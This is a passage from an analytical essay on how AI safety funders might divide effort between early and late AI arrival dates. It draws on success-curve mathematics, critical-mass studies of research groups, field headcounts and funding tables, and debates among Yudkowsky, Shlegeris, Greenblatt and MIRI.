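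The same calculation works for any number of problems, n. Returns increase as long as each problem's chance of failure is above 1/n. When it falls to 1/n, the overall chance of success is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 25 per cent for two problems, 32 per cent for four and 34 per cent for eight, and never exceeds 37 per cent for any n. A plan with eight independent conditions, each 90 per cent likely to hold, has a 43 per cent chance of success, so its returns are already diminishing. So on curves like this one, a joint requirement produces increasing returns only for someone who thinks success is fairly unlikely.

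### What this means for a budget

A year of pause gives researchers more time on every problem, but a unit of money usually pays for work on only one. A funder who faces four problems therefore has to spend 40 units to give each one 10, so the convex part of the curve, where returns are increasing, is four times as long in money as in years.

Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and success in either case requires solving the same four problems. With 40 units of effort, putting everything on one date gives an 18.9 per cent chance of success and splitting gives 17.5 per cent. With 120 units, splitting does better, with a 46 per cent chance against 42 per cent. The two policies are equally likely to succeed at just under 90 units.

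The case for concentration is much stronger if the problems are nearly untouched. Suppose each problem starts with a 10 per cent chance of being solved, instead of 50 per cent, and every 10 units again halve the chance of failure. With a budget of 80 units, concentrating it on one date gives an 18 per cent chance of success, and splitting it gives 9 per cent. So how far each problem is from a solution matters more than the number of problems.

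Once a funder has chosen a date, the same joint requirement is a reason to spread the money across the problems that must be solved by then. In Wei Dai's example, spending all 40 units on one problem raises its chance of being solved to 97 per cent but leaves the other three at 50, for an overall chance of 12 per cent. Spending ten units on each problem gives an overall chance of 32 per cent. If the problems differ, the next unit should go where it raises the chance of success by the largest proportion. An extra percentage point is worth three times as much on a problem with a 30 per cent chance of being solved as on one with a 90 per cent chance.

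A funder who concentrates on a date by backing a few large organisations may lose this breadth. *The Interdependence of Research Funding Concentration, Policy Priorities, and Problem Choice* uses data on 65,000 grants from seven British research councils and fifteen Danish funders. It finds that concentrating money on few researchers and steering it towards chosen themes narrows the range of topics.

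### The case for short pauses

Wei Dai gave two other reasons why later years might be worth more. People could use a pause to enhance human intelligence, and each new cohort of enhanced people might greatly speed up work on the remaining problems. Humanity might also come to understand enough to make a good decision about AI, such as extending the pause until the risk is acceptable, and the last bit of progress before that decision would be extremely valuable. The first reason matters only if AI arrives decades from now. The second involves a threshold, but nobody knows where it lies, so the expected benefit of crossing it is spread over many possible levels of progress, as it is when the difficulty of alignment is uncertain.

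MacAskill thinks that lengthening an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software, has returns that diminish at least as fast as on a logarithmic curve. He thinks stretching it from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as stretching it from one decade to two, and would be far easier. He argues that most research has diminishing returns, that nobody knows how hard the problems are, and that even a short pause would make events less likely to take people by surprise.

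He also argues that because nobody can do better than solve a problem completely, the curve must flatten faster than a logarithm. But a ceiling only implies that returns eventually diminish. Wei Dai's curve for four problems also has a ceiling, yet the curve gets steeper for the first ten years.

Much of the disagreement is about how long the problems take to solve. Even on Wei Dai's curve for one problem, where returns always diminish, going from six months to a year adds only 1.6 percentage points, while going from ten years to twenty adds 12.5. On a logarithmic curve, the two gains would be equal. Someone who expects useful progress within months will therefore favour a short pause, whether there is one problem or several.

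MacAskill also objected to asking whether people can "solve" these problems, and preferred to ask how much good the work is likely to do. If each of the four problems affects a separate quarter of the future's value, solving three of them secures three quarters of it. The expected share then matches the one-problem column of the table, and returns diminish from the start. Wei Dai, however, was considering a near-optimal future, which a single failure could prevent. Joint requirements are therefore a better argument for concentrating effort if the goal is the best possible future than if it is mainly human survival.

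### When the problems are related

Wei Dai's figures assume that success on each problem is independent of success on the others. But a competent government or a trustworthy AI researcher might help with all of them. MacAskill hopes to direct AIs at these problems without waiting for a pause. Wei Dai replies that people are poor judges of progress on philosophical questions, so it might be easier for an AI to win their approval than to find the right answers. That failure could also affect several problems at once.

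To see what correlation does, suppose that with probability ρ the four problems succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance of solving all four is then

ρf(x) + (1 − ρ)f(x)⁴,

and ρ is also the correlation between any two of the problems. If ρ is 0.25, returns increase for about eight years instead of ten. If it is 0.5 or more, they never increase. At 0.5, the chance of success starts at 28 per cent, and the first three decades add 25, 20 and 12 percentage points. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore enough to remove the increasing returns from four problems of this kind, however far from a solution they start.

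A funder's uncertainty about whether AI safety research in general is easy or hard also creates correlation between problems, because learning of success on one should make success on the others seem more likely. The case for concentration then needs more support than a list of separate things that must go right.

### Why small efforts can fail

A group can be too small to achieve much for several reasons, which favour different arrival dates.

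Fixed costs, such as buying computing equipment or negotiating access to a company's models, favour concentrating effort only if they must be met separately for each arrival date. Other funders have already covered many of these costs for early arrival. For late arrival, the equipment researchers will need may not exist yet, so a funder may have to wait to buy it.

A minimum team size is the number of people who must work together to do a job at all, or to do it well. It is a reason not to split a small staff between two programmes with little in common. It doesn't favour either arrival date, since a team that studies today's models could later study different ones.

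Sequential work, in which each step depends on the result of the one before, favours planning for late arrival, because money can't buy the years it needs. It also favours starting now. Time also limits what organisations can do with money, though less severely. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety, argues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

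A field can grow on its own if each researcher brings in more than one replacement before leaving. Below that rate, it shrinks without continued outside support. This kind of growth favours late arrival, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model. At 21 per cent a year, one additional researcher in 2025 becomes 1.8 by 2028 and 6.7 by 2035, if existing researchers are the reason newcomers join.

Recent experience has weakened the case against field-building for early arrival. Kairos (2026), an organisation that runs training programmes and supports university groups, used to think its best participants needed one to three years to start doing useful work. It now estimates five to nine months and attributes most of the change to a greater sense of urgency. The new estimate covers only roughly the top tenth of participants in one programme and the top 30 per cent in another, and it comes from an organisation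 explaining its own expansion. If it is roughly right, training someone in early 2027 could help with an arrival in 2028.

A political coalition may need a minimum number of votes, companies or countries before it can change anything. An international limit on AI training may achieve little if half the leading developers stay outside it. Coalitions usually take years to build, which favours concentrating on a late arrival date, but an alarming incident could bring one together quickly.

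### Evidence from research groups

The best-known measurements of critical mass in research come from Ralph Kenna, a mathematician at Coventry University, and Bertrand Berche, a physicist in Nancy. Their model starts from the fact that a group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If each person contributes an amount a and each pair adds an amount b by working together, the group's total strength is

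S = Na + ½N(N − 1)b.

Strength per person then rises linearly as the group grows, so total strength rises faster than the number of people. Beyond some size, people can no longer communicate usefully with all their colleagues. The group breaks into smaller ones, and strength per person levels off or rises more slowly.

Kenna and Berche (2011), in *Statistics of statisticians*, tested this on Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which funding bodies graded universities' research. The data covered 30 submissions in statistics and operational research, with about 389 researchers in total. A submission's score depended mainly on how much of its work the assessors considered world-leading or internationally excellent. Scores rose with the number of researchers up to about 17 (± 6), and above that showed no relationship with size.

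Applying their fitted line to groups of different sizes shows where returns increase. Each total is the score per person times the number of people.

| Size of group | Score per person | Total | Added by the next researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 90 | 32 |
| 9 | 32 | 289 | 51 |
| 15 | 44 | 653 | 74 |
| 25 | 51 | 1,275 | 51 |

The relationship weakens at a group size that Kenna and Berche call the upper critical mass, about 18 people in this field. The lower critical mass is half that, about nine people, with a margin of error of three. A new researcher adds the most to a group between these two sizes. At the lower critical mass, a new researcher adds as much as in a very large group. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (2010) describes groups below the lower critical mass as vulnerable to extinction.

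On these figures, one group of 18 produces about 50% more than two groups of nine, but one group of 36 produces almost the same as two groups of 18. Returns increase over a range of group sizes that a single grant could cover, then become roughly constant. Jump (2010), in *Truth in numbers*, reported Kenna and Berche's conclusion that concentrating money on a few large universities was not the best way to maximise research quality.

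The minimum varies by subject. Kenna and Berche put it at about six people in applied mathematics, where the data were clearer, and at two or fewer in pure mathematics. According to *Two cultures* (2020), they have published figures for more than 25 disciplines. AI safety was not a subject in the 2008 exercise, and its experimental teams may need more people than its theoretical ones.

These results are weaker evidence of a critical mass than the term suggests. Quality doesn't jump at any particular size. In the field of statistics, the data could not rule out a single straight line with no break, and a logarithmic curve fitted almost as well. The estimate also depends on leaving out the largest submission, a joint one from two Edinburgh universities that scored badly. Good departments attract staff and money, so the relationship probably exists partly because quality increases size. A submission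 also may not include a whole research group. Coventry's mathematicians once submitted nine people, although more than 15 had contributed to the research.

### Evidence from research grants

Studies of grants mostly find diminishing returns. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely, and a substantial body of evidence showed that performance levelled off or rose more slowly as grants grew. They cautioned in Research Professional News that the results were not clear-cut and that many of the studies had weaknesses.

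*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and Larivière, 2016), one of the larger studies, covered 12,720 researchers in Quebec over fifteen years. It compared each researcher's funding with how many papers they published and how often others cited them. Extra funding generally added less output the more a researcher already had, and the best-funded researchers did not stand out on either measure.

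These studies warn against very large grants to a few people, but they are weaker evidence about whether research needs a minimum amount of funding. Most of them compare researchers who already have a laboratory, a salary and colleagues, so someone else has paid the fixed costs. They also measure output by adding up papers and citations, which counts each result separately. Research that succeeds only if it solves all of four problems could have increasing returns overall even if each grant within it had diminishing returns.

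### Evidence from collective action

In 1985 the sociologists Pamela Oliver, Gerald Marwell and Ruy Teixeira analysed how a critical mass forms in collective action, such as a campaign for a public good. Their theory depends on how results grow with contributions. If returns diminish, the first contributions achieve the most, so later people have little reason to join. If returns increase, the first contributions achieve almost nothing, so the campaign may never begin, but once it has begun, each contribution makes the next one more worthwhile.

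A campaign with increasing returns therefore needs a few people with unusual interest or resources to contribute during the early stage, when contributions achieve little. A large AI safety funder could do this for a political coalition. As with an S-shaped curve, the funder would learn little about the coalition's prospects from a small pilot grant. But the theory is mathematical, and a funder can't use it to determine which kind of returns a particular campaign will have.

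Damon Centola and colleagues produced a tipping point in an experiment published in 2018. They placed 194 people in ten online groups. Members met in pairs, saw a picture of a face and earned money if they both gave it the same name. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added people instructed to keep using a different one. The newcomers changed the group's choice when they made up about a quarter of the group, but failed when they were fewer.

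The result shows that a minority can go from almost no influence to complete success with a small increase in numbers. The one-quarter threshold probably doesn't apply to AI policy, because the participants gained nothing by defending one name over another and nobody paid for an opposing campaign. AI companies and governments have a great deal at stake, so a coalition that wants to restrict them could need much more support. It could need much less if a few officials control the decision.

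### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's 2022 count was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The fitted growth rates are 21 per cent a year for technical staff and about 30 per cent for the others. At those rates, the field would have around 1,400 people in 2026.

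The true number is probably higher than 1,100. The author estimated staff from websites, professional profiles and published work, and a commenter calculated from past revisions that the technical count might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from one provider, BlueDot Impact, now have full-time roles in AI safety. Unless almost everybody in the field took those courses, either that total is too low or BlueDot uses a broader definition. Todd is fairly confident that thousands of people, but not tens of thousands, work on misalignment alone. In March 2026, Olson still thought the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*).

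Money has grown much faster than staff. The table uses figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers philanthropic funders and was last updated on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m |
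| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Others | $32m | $138m |
| Total | About $570m | About $1,850m |

The table counts some money twice because funders give to one another. The 2026 figure includes planned spending that may not happen. By November, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it described in June. Some grants will pay for several years of work. The table leaves out what companies and governments spend on their own safety staff.

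Even allowing generously for these problems, philanthropic money per person has risen sharply, from about $0.5 million in 2025 to $1.3 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff shortage is the main limit on its impact. Another large increase in money may therefore achieve little until more people can use it well.

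The supply of beginners is growing quickly. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that training programmes will produce about 2,000 research fellows in 2026, more than the field's technical staff in the 2025 count. Kairos received 6,000 applications for one round of its research programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier. But experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers remain scarce, and the training programmes will prepare only about 300 people for other kinds of work. The field has enough applicants to keep growing, but may grow more slowly if it can't find managers.

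### Whether either date has enough

In the 2025 count, 38 of the 66 active technical groups had five people or fewer, but those groups employed only a fifth of the researchers. About three quarters of researchers worked in groups of at least nine, which is Kenna and Berche's lower figure for statisticians. Nearly half worked in groups of at least 18. Smaller groups may get some of the benefits of size by sharing offices and working with one another.

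Some kinds of research had far more people working on them than others. Evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. AI control tries to prevent harm from a model that may be misaligned. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals.

| Type of research | Groups in 2025 | Full-time staff | Largest group |
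|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 40 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 50 |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Other theory | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The count gives each organisation a single label, so a control team inside a large laboratory is counted under the laboratory's label, not under control. The totals for the smaller subjects are therefore likely to be too low.

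Evaluations and interpretability have passed any plausible minimum team size for early arrival. Both mainly study the kind of model that would matter if AI arrived before 2030, and more funding for them probably brings diminishing returns. AI control was close to the minimum in 2025 but has since attracted much more money, including a recommended grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. Critical mass is therefore a weak reason to spend a whole budget on early arrival. Joint requirements could be a stronger reason if success under early arrival needs several unrelated things, most of which are still unlikely.

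The field as a whole could still be too small for an early date. The discussion of the 2025 count compares AI safety with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and with Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine, which had about 2,000. (The figures came from ChatGPT with web search.) At 21 per cent growth, the technical field would reach 3,000 people in 2033 or 2034, too late for an arrival before 2030. But the discussion also mentions the Apollo programme, with 400,000 workers, and Newton, who discovered the law of gravitation alone. These examples vary too widely to establish a minimum size for the field.

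The total is less of a concern if arrival is late. On current trends, the technical field would have about 4,000 people by 2035. TNW reports a projection that wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic could produce $37 billion a year in new giving across all causes. A twentieth of that would match everything Manifund expects AI safety philanthropists to give in 2026. But the projection depends on the value of AI companies, which could fall. Coefficient Giving also supplies more than half the money in the table, and if it withdrew, the field might no longer grow by itself.

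The clearest shortage in 2025 was in theory that doesn't depend on today's models, with twelve people in four groups working on agent foundations and other theory. Such theory may matter most if AI arrives late and uses a different design. New funding is already reducing this shortage. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman found an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. If theorists benefit from working together as much as statisticians do, one group of 18 would produce more than twice as much as six groups of three, but if they are more like pure mathematicians, the small groups may already be large enough.

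## The logistic success curve and working where the odds are even

It is hard to tell from headcounts and budgets where an arrival date falls on its success curve, so many people in AI safety start by estimating the chance that things go well if AI arrives at that date. They then assume an S-shaped curve called the logistic and infer how much more effort would help. They usually conclude that effort does the most good where the chance of success is about 50 per cent.

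### Odds and log odds

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 4. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. They are zero at even odds, negative below and positive above. On a logistic curve, each unit of progress adds the same amount to the log odds. If p is the chance of success and z the log odds, then

z = ln(p/(1 − p)) and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

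The slope of p against z is p(1 − p). It is low near zero because multiplying a tiny chance of success still leaves it tiny, and low near 100 per cent because little chance of failure remains. The last column of the table shows how probable a date must be for effort on it to help as much as effort on a date where the odds of success are even, if a unit of effort shifts the log odds equally on both.

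| Chance of success | Slope p(1 − p) | Probability needed, relative to a date at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | Equal |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 1.2 times |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 times |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 25 times |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.001 | 250 times |

The slope of the curve changes little around the middle. Someone who puts the chance of success between 30 and 70 per cent for every arrival date can almost ignore the slope and focus on how likely each date is and how much other people are doing. The slope matters a great deal only to people who think success is nearly hopeless or nearly certain for some date.

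### How the curve entered AI safety

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Yudkowsky, an investor called Amber asks Coral, a computer-security expert, for tips to pass on to the boss of her drone company, who sees no need to think about security yet. Amber would be happy to raise the chance of a secure system from 0 to 10 per cent. Coral replies that hard work multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are a million to one, a fivefold improvement still leaves them at 200,000 to one. Coral would consider helping a project that started with a 15 per cent chance. The same improvement would raise that chance to 47 per cent, a gain in probability about 80,000 times as large.

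Yudkowsky applied the idea to human survival in his "Death with Dignity" post of 1 April 2022. He thought the chance of survival was so low that it would still round to 0 per cent if doubled. To keep people motivated, he suggested that they measure progress in log odds, so that a project that doubled a tiny chance of survival would earn one "bit" of dignity. According to Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in conversations in late 2021, which suggests that the post was not just an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky also used the curve to decide when to work hard. He had pushed himself hardest, and partly burned out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50 per cent.

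Log odds are a reasonable score for humanity's overall chance of success, since anything that raises one raises the other. But they mislead a funder who scores each arrival date separately and adds up the scores. Doubling the odds adds one bit to the score for any date, but it raises the chance of success by 17 percentage points at a date with even odds and by only one point at a date with a 1 per cent chance.

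Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success is a logistic function of the gap between alignment progress and the difficulty of alignment. Someone unsure of the difficulty, he argues, should then prefer a project that helps in worlds where the chance of disaster is 50 per cent over one that helps where it is 1 or 99 per cent. Many prominent researchers put the overall chance of disaster well below 50 per cent, and Shlegeris thinks this is basically why they often work on scenarios worse than they expect. People who think disaster is more likely than not should work on scenarios better than they expect.

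Karnofsky places humanity on the steep part of the curve. In *Success without dignity* he argues that events could still go many different ways, and that marginal effort is most valuable when they can. Even if he put the chance of success as low as 10 per cent, his view would differ greatly from Yudkowsky's in practice, because the curve is nine times as steep at 10 per cent as at 1 per cent.

### Opposite advice about arrival dates

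Most people who apply the curve to timelines think that early arrival is more dangerous than late arrival. They can still disagree about which date to work on. Write p(S) for the chance of success if AI arrives soon and p(L) for the chance if it arrives later. The early slope minus the late slope is

p(S)(1 − p(S)) − p(L)(1 − p(L)) = (p(L) − p(S)) × (p(S) + p(L) − 1).

When early arrival is more dangerous than late arrival, the success curve is steeper for early arrival if and only if the two chances of success add up to more than 100 per cent.

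| Planner | Success if early | Success if late | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 1% | 30% | Late, by 21 times |
| Optimist | 70% | 95% | Early, by 4.4 times |

The pessimist, who agrees with Krueger that early arrival may be hopeless, should work on late arrival unless early arrival is more than about 95 per cent likely. The optimist should work on early arrival unless late arrival is more than 82 per cent likely.

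Oscar Delaney's list of reasons for favoring short or long timelines includes "playing to your outs" and "firefighting." In card games, an out is a card that could still save a losing player. People who think disaster is very likely should expect that, if humanity survives, AI will probably have arrived late, so playing to their outs means focusing on long timelines. Firefighting is for people who think disaster is unlikely. Most of the danger they see may lie in unusually short timelines, so they should focus on those.

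The benefit of effort depends on the slope of the logistic curve, which is proportional to p(1 − p). Playing to your outs favours dates with a high p, and firefighting favours dates with a high 1 − p, so each principle reflects only one of the two factors. An example with three equally likely periods, whose chances of success vary widely, shows the difference.

| Period | Chance of success | Chance of disaster | Slope |
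|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 1% | 99% | 0.0099 |
| 2028 to 2035 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| After 2035 | 95% | 5% | 0.0475 |

Someone who followed only the firefighting principle would choose the first period, and someone who only played to their outs would choose the last, but effort does the most good in the middle one. Delaney recommends each principle only to people with extreme estimates, and it works well for them. If success is unlikely at every date, 1 − p is always close to 1 and only p varies much, so playing to outs works. If success is likely at every date, p is always close to 1 and only 1 − p varies much, so firefighting works.

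Greenblatt takes the firefighting side. Replying to Ord's essay on broad timelines, he argued that most people in AI safety should focus on short timelines, partly because they are riskier and riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work. He added that this depends on his views about the level of risk, and the formula shows how. His earlier estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover, 25 and 93 per cent for the worst and best of his five plans, add up to more than 100 per cent, and the slope is nearly three times as steep in the riskier world. Had he put the lower figure at 5 per cent, the safer world would have had the steeper slope. (Those estimates concern political will, not arrival dates, so they only illustrate his point.)

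The answer can also depend on what counts as success. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that much of the field's work should aim at an excellent future instead of mere survival, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He doesn't currently accept it but is very uncertain. The curve gives the objection some support. If humanity's chance of survival is 60 per cent with early arrival and 80 per cent with late arrival, the curve for survival is steeper at the early date. If the chances of an excellent future are 5 and 15 per cent, the curve for that goal is steeper at the late date. The same person could therefore reasonably back different dates for the two goals.

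### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI (2025) says its main focus was technical research from 2000 to about 2022. According to MIRI (2024), it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and began turning to public warnings and governance research in 2023. It now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

MIRI gave two reasons for the change in its April 2024 newsletter. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for long enough to find a realistic way forward. The pessimism took effect first. In December 2020, more than two years before the political opening, Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI cut its research because of this pessimism and chose its new work because it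 had more hope of government action.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, based that hope on events in 2023. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had drawn a better response than MIRI expected. Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The majority leader of the US Senate had opened a forum there by asking attendees for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but it seemed more likely to do so than any other plan he knew of.

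Bourgon compared the plans' chances of success rather than the slopes of their curves. Near the bottom of a logistic curve this makes little difference, because the slope, p(1 − p), is close to p. His reasoning therefore fits the curve if a unit of effort shifts each plan's log odds by about the same amount.

The case differs from playing to your outs in one important way, because MIRI is trying to make AI arrive late and not just preparing for the possibility that it will. In the model, that changes the probability of each scenario. Moving a small amount of probability d from early to late arrival raises the overall chance of success by

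d × (p(L) − p(S)).

With the pessimist's figures of 1 and 30 per cent, each percentage point of probability that MIRI shifts from early to late arrival adds 0.29 of a point to the overall chance of success. If early arrival were 50 per cent likely, direct work on it would have to raise the chance of success in that case from 1 to about 1.6 per cent to match that gain. Making a date less likely can therefore be well worthwhile even when working on it directly is nearly hopeless.

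MIRI's stated beliefs make delay look especially good. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. On this view, effort targeted at either date has a low expected return, because early arrival is likely but hopeless and late arrival is more promising but unlikely. The obvious alternative is to make late arrival more likely.

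A halt helps only if later arrival offers a better chance of success. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while keeping today's safe applications available. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people with enhanced intelligence will eventually solve alignment. If the science did not improve and no more capable scientists appeared, a halt would postpone the disaster without making it less likely.

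In December 2025, MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. One staff member had disagreed with the 2024 strategy, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. By the autumn of 2026, AI company heads and over a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. This is some evidence that MIRI's bet on public opinion was reasonable, though a call for a slowdown is much weaker than an enforceable agreement.

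### The first unit and the rest

A steep success curve is a good reason to spend the next unit of effort on a date. Whether to spend the rest of the budget there too depends on how the slope changes. On the logistic curve, the slope changes at the rate p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where p is the chance of success. This rate is positive below 50 per cent, zero at 50 per cent and negative above. At even odds, the next unit raises the chance of success more than it would anywhere else on the curve, but each later unit raises it less than the one before. Shlegeris's rule therefore selects the point where increasing returns end, so by itself it gives a large funder no reason to back a single date.

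By contrast, when a date has a 1 per cent chance of success, the next unit of effort raises that chance very little, and each later unit raises it more. The table compares this date with a late date that is equally likely to be the arrival date but starts at even odds of success. Each unit of effort doubles the odds of success on the date that receives it, and the funder can spend only whole units.

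| Budget | Chance of success, all on late arrival | Chance of success, all on early arrival | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 34% | 26% | All late |
| 3 units | 45% | 29% | All late |
| 6 units | 50% | 45% | All late |
| 7 units | 50% | 53% | All early |
| 10 units | 50% | 71% | 8 early and 2 late, for 76% |

A small funder should work only on the date at even odds, but a funder with ten units should put most of them on the date that looks hopeless. If the larger funder instead gave each successive unit to the date where it would add more, six would go to late arrival and four to early arrival, and the chance of success would be 56 per cent instead of 76.

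### What the horizontal axis measures

That table assumes that doubling the odds costs the same every time. If it does, seven units turn a 1 per cent chance into a 56 per cent chance, which seems too easy. Shlegeris's curve has alignment progress on its horizontal axis, but a funder has money, and each step of progress may cost more than the last. A natural alternative is that each doubling of total effort multiplies the odds by the same factor. The odds then grow as a power of effort,

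p/(1 − p) = (x/M)^k,

where x is total effort, M is the effort that gives even odds, and k measures how strongly the odds respond. On a graph with the logarithm of effort along the bottom, this is a logistic curve for any k. With effort itself along the bottom, the slope is kp(1 − p)/x, and it changes at the rate

kp(1 − p) × (k(1 − 2p) − 1)/x².

This is positive only while p is below (k − 1)/(2k). If k is 1 or less, returns diminish from the first unit, even though the curve is S-shaped on the logarithmic graph. For larger k, returns increase at first but start to diminish before the chance of success reaches 50 per cent.

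Like the log-normal curve, the logistic curve can describe a sharp threshold D of unknown size. The more precisely the planner can estimate D, the higher k is. The last column shows the corresponding range.

| k | Doubling effort multiplies the odds by | Returns increase while the chance of success is below | Chance of success at break-even scale | Width of the 80% interval for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
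| 1 | 2 | Never | None | 81-fold |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 17% | 33% | 19-fold |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 50% | 9-fold |
| 3 | 8 | 33% | 67% | 4.3-fold |
| 5 | 32 | 40% | 80% | 2.4-fold |

The row for k = 2 is the S-shaped curve x²/(x² + 2500) from the earlier examples. Someone who draws a logistic curve for alignment and concludes that returns must increase at first is assuming that k is above 1. Here that means the top of the 80 per cent interval for D is less than 81 times the bottom, which is a substantial claim about a problem as poorly understood as alignment.

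The choice of axis can also reverse the advice about which date to fund next. Take k = 1 and two equally likely dates, the first with a 1 per cent chance of success and the second with 50 per cent. A planner who knows only these percentages cannot tell which date to choose. If both problems are equally hard and the first has a low chance only because few people have worked on it, the next unit of effort does almost four times as much good at the first date as at the second. If both have received the same effort and the first has a low chance because it is harder, the next unit does 25 times as much good at the second.

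### Crowding and tractability

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, raised related objections in a comment on Shlegeris's argument. He liked the illustration but denied that it singled out worlds with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If everyone else worked on those worlds and nobody worked on worlds with a 90 per cent chance, he would probably choose the 90 per cent worlds. He also thought progress was probably easier in worlds with a 10 per cent chance than in those with 50, so he would choose the 10 per cent worlds if both were equally neglected.

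Crowding and tractability both enter the formula for the slope, kp(1 − p)/x. Crowding raises x, which lowers the marginal return, while tractability raises k, which increases it. A date with a 10 or 90 per cent chance of success has the same marginal return as one at even odds if the even-odds date has received 2.8 times as much effort, or if its own odds respond 2.8 times as strongly. Either difference is plausible. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues expected ten times as much late work as early work. At that ratio, if k is equal and the two dates are equally likely, an early date with only a 2.6 per cent chance of success has as high a marginal return as a late date at even odds.

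Shlegeris's rule is therefore useful mainly for ruling out extreme cases. A date with a 0.1 per cent chance of success needs a 250-fold advantage in probability, neglect or tractability to match a date with even odds, and few dates have one. Between about 5 and 95 per cent, those other factors can easily outweigh the difference in slope.

### Planning inside a convenient world

Yudkowsky accepts the curve but has warned against using it to justify assuming that unpleasant facts are false. People meet such a fact, reason that they are doomed if it is true, and so assume it isn't. Then they do the same with the next one. Each assumption makes the world they are planning for less probable, and he thinks most people who reason this way don't count how many they have made. He adds that if there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only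 once.

The problem grows quickly with each added assumption. A planner might assume that AI arrives late (a 40 per cent chance), that governments enforce a halt (20 per cent) and that a particular theory of alignment is correct (30 per cent). If these are independent, the plan applies to 2.4 per cent of possible futures. Even with a 50 per cent chance of success in those futures, the weighted slope is 0.006. A planner who made no assumptions and had a 0.6 per cent chance of success would face the same slope.

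Yudkowsky has other reasons for caution. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something went unexpectedly well and people who had kept a realistic view were ready to use it. He also thinks desperate schemes usually do harm and take resources from people preparing for the world as it is.

Ladish agrees that people shouldn't bet on one unlikely scheme, but he finds "dying with dignity" demoralising and prefers to talk about "outs", the remaining ways to succeed. He distinguishes assuming something improbable because it is comforting from working on a condition that any successful plan must meet. A workable plan probably needs several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to happen in time. He also thinks that if nobody can see an out, people should look for one.

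Several commenters on Ladish's essay replied that card players know which cards remain in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways AI might turn out well. Someone who assumes they have thought of every out may damage the ones they missed. One commenter also pointed out that a plan that does enormous harm is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so even a few people who draw the wrong lesson could outweigh many who draw the right one.

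Choosing an arrival date is less vulnerable to this criticism than most such assumptions because forecasters, though they disagree, publish probabilities for dates. A funder who backs a date with a 30 per cent chance can include that figure in the calculation. The danger comes from further assumptions, which people often add without giving them a probability. Planners who assume late arrival, in particular, may also assume other things they would like to be true, such as wiser governments, better theory and more time.

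### Outcomes that may already be fixed

In *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a talk on AI governance, Garfinkel describes a "bumper" scenario, in which humanity will be fine whatever it does, and a "waterfall" scenario, in which it is doomed regardless. In the "tightrope" scenario between them, survival depends on a difficult but achievable level of protection. He advises people who work on catastrophic safety risks to plan mostly as if they are on the tightrope, because their work can change the outcome only there. Others use the phrase "affectable worlds" for much the same idea.

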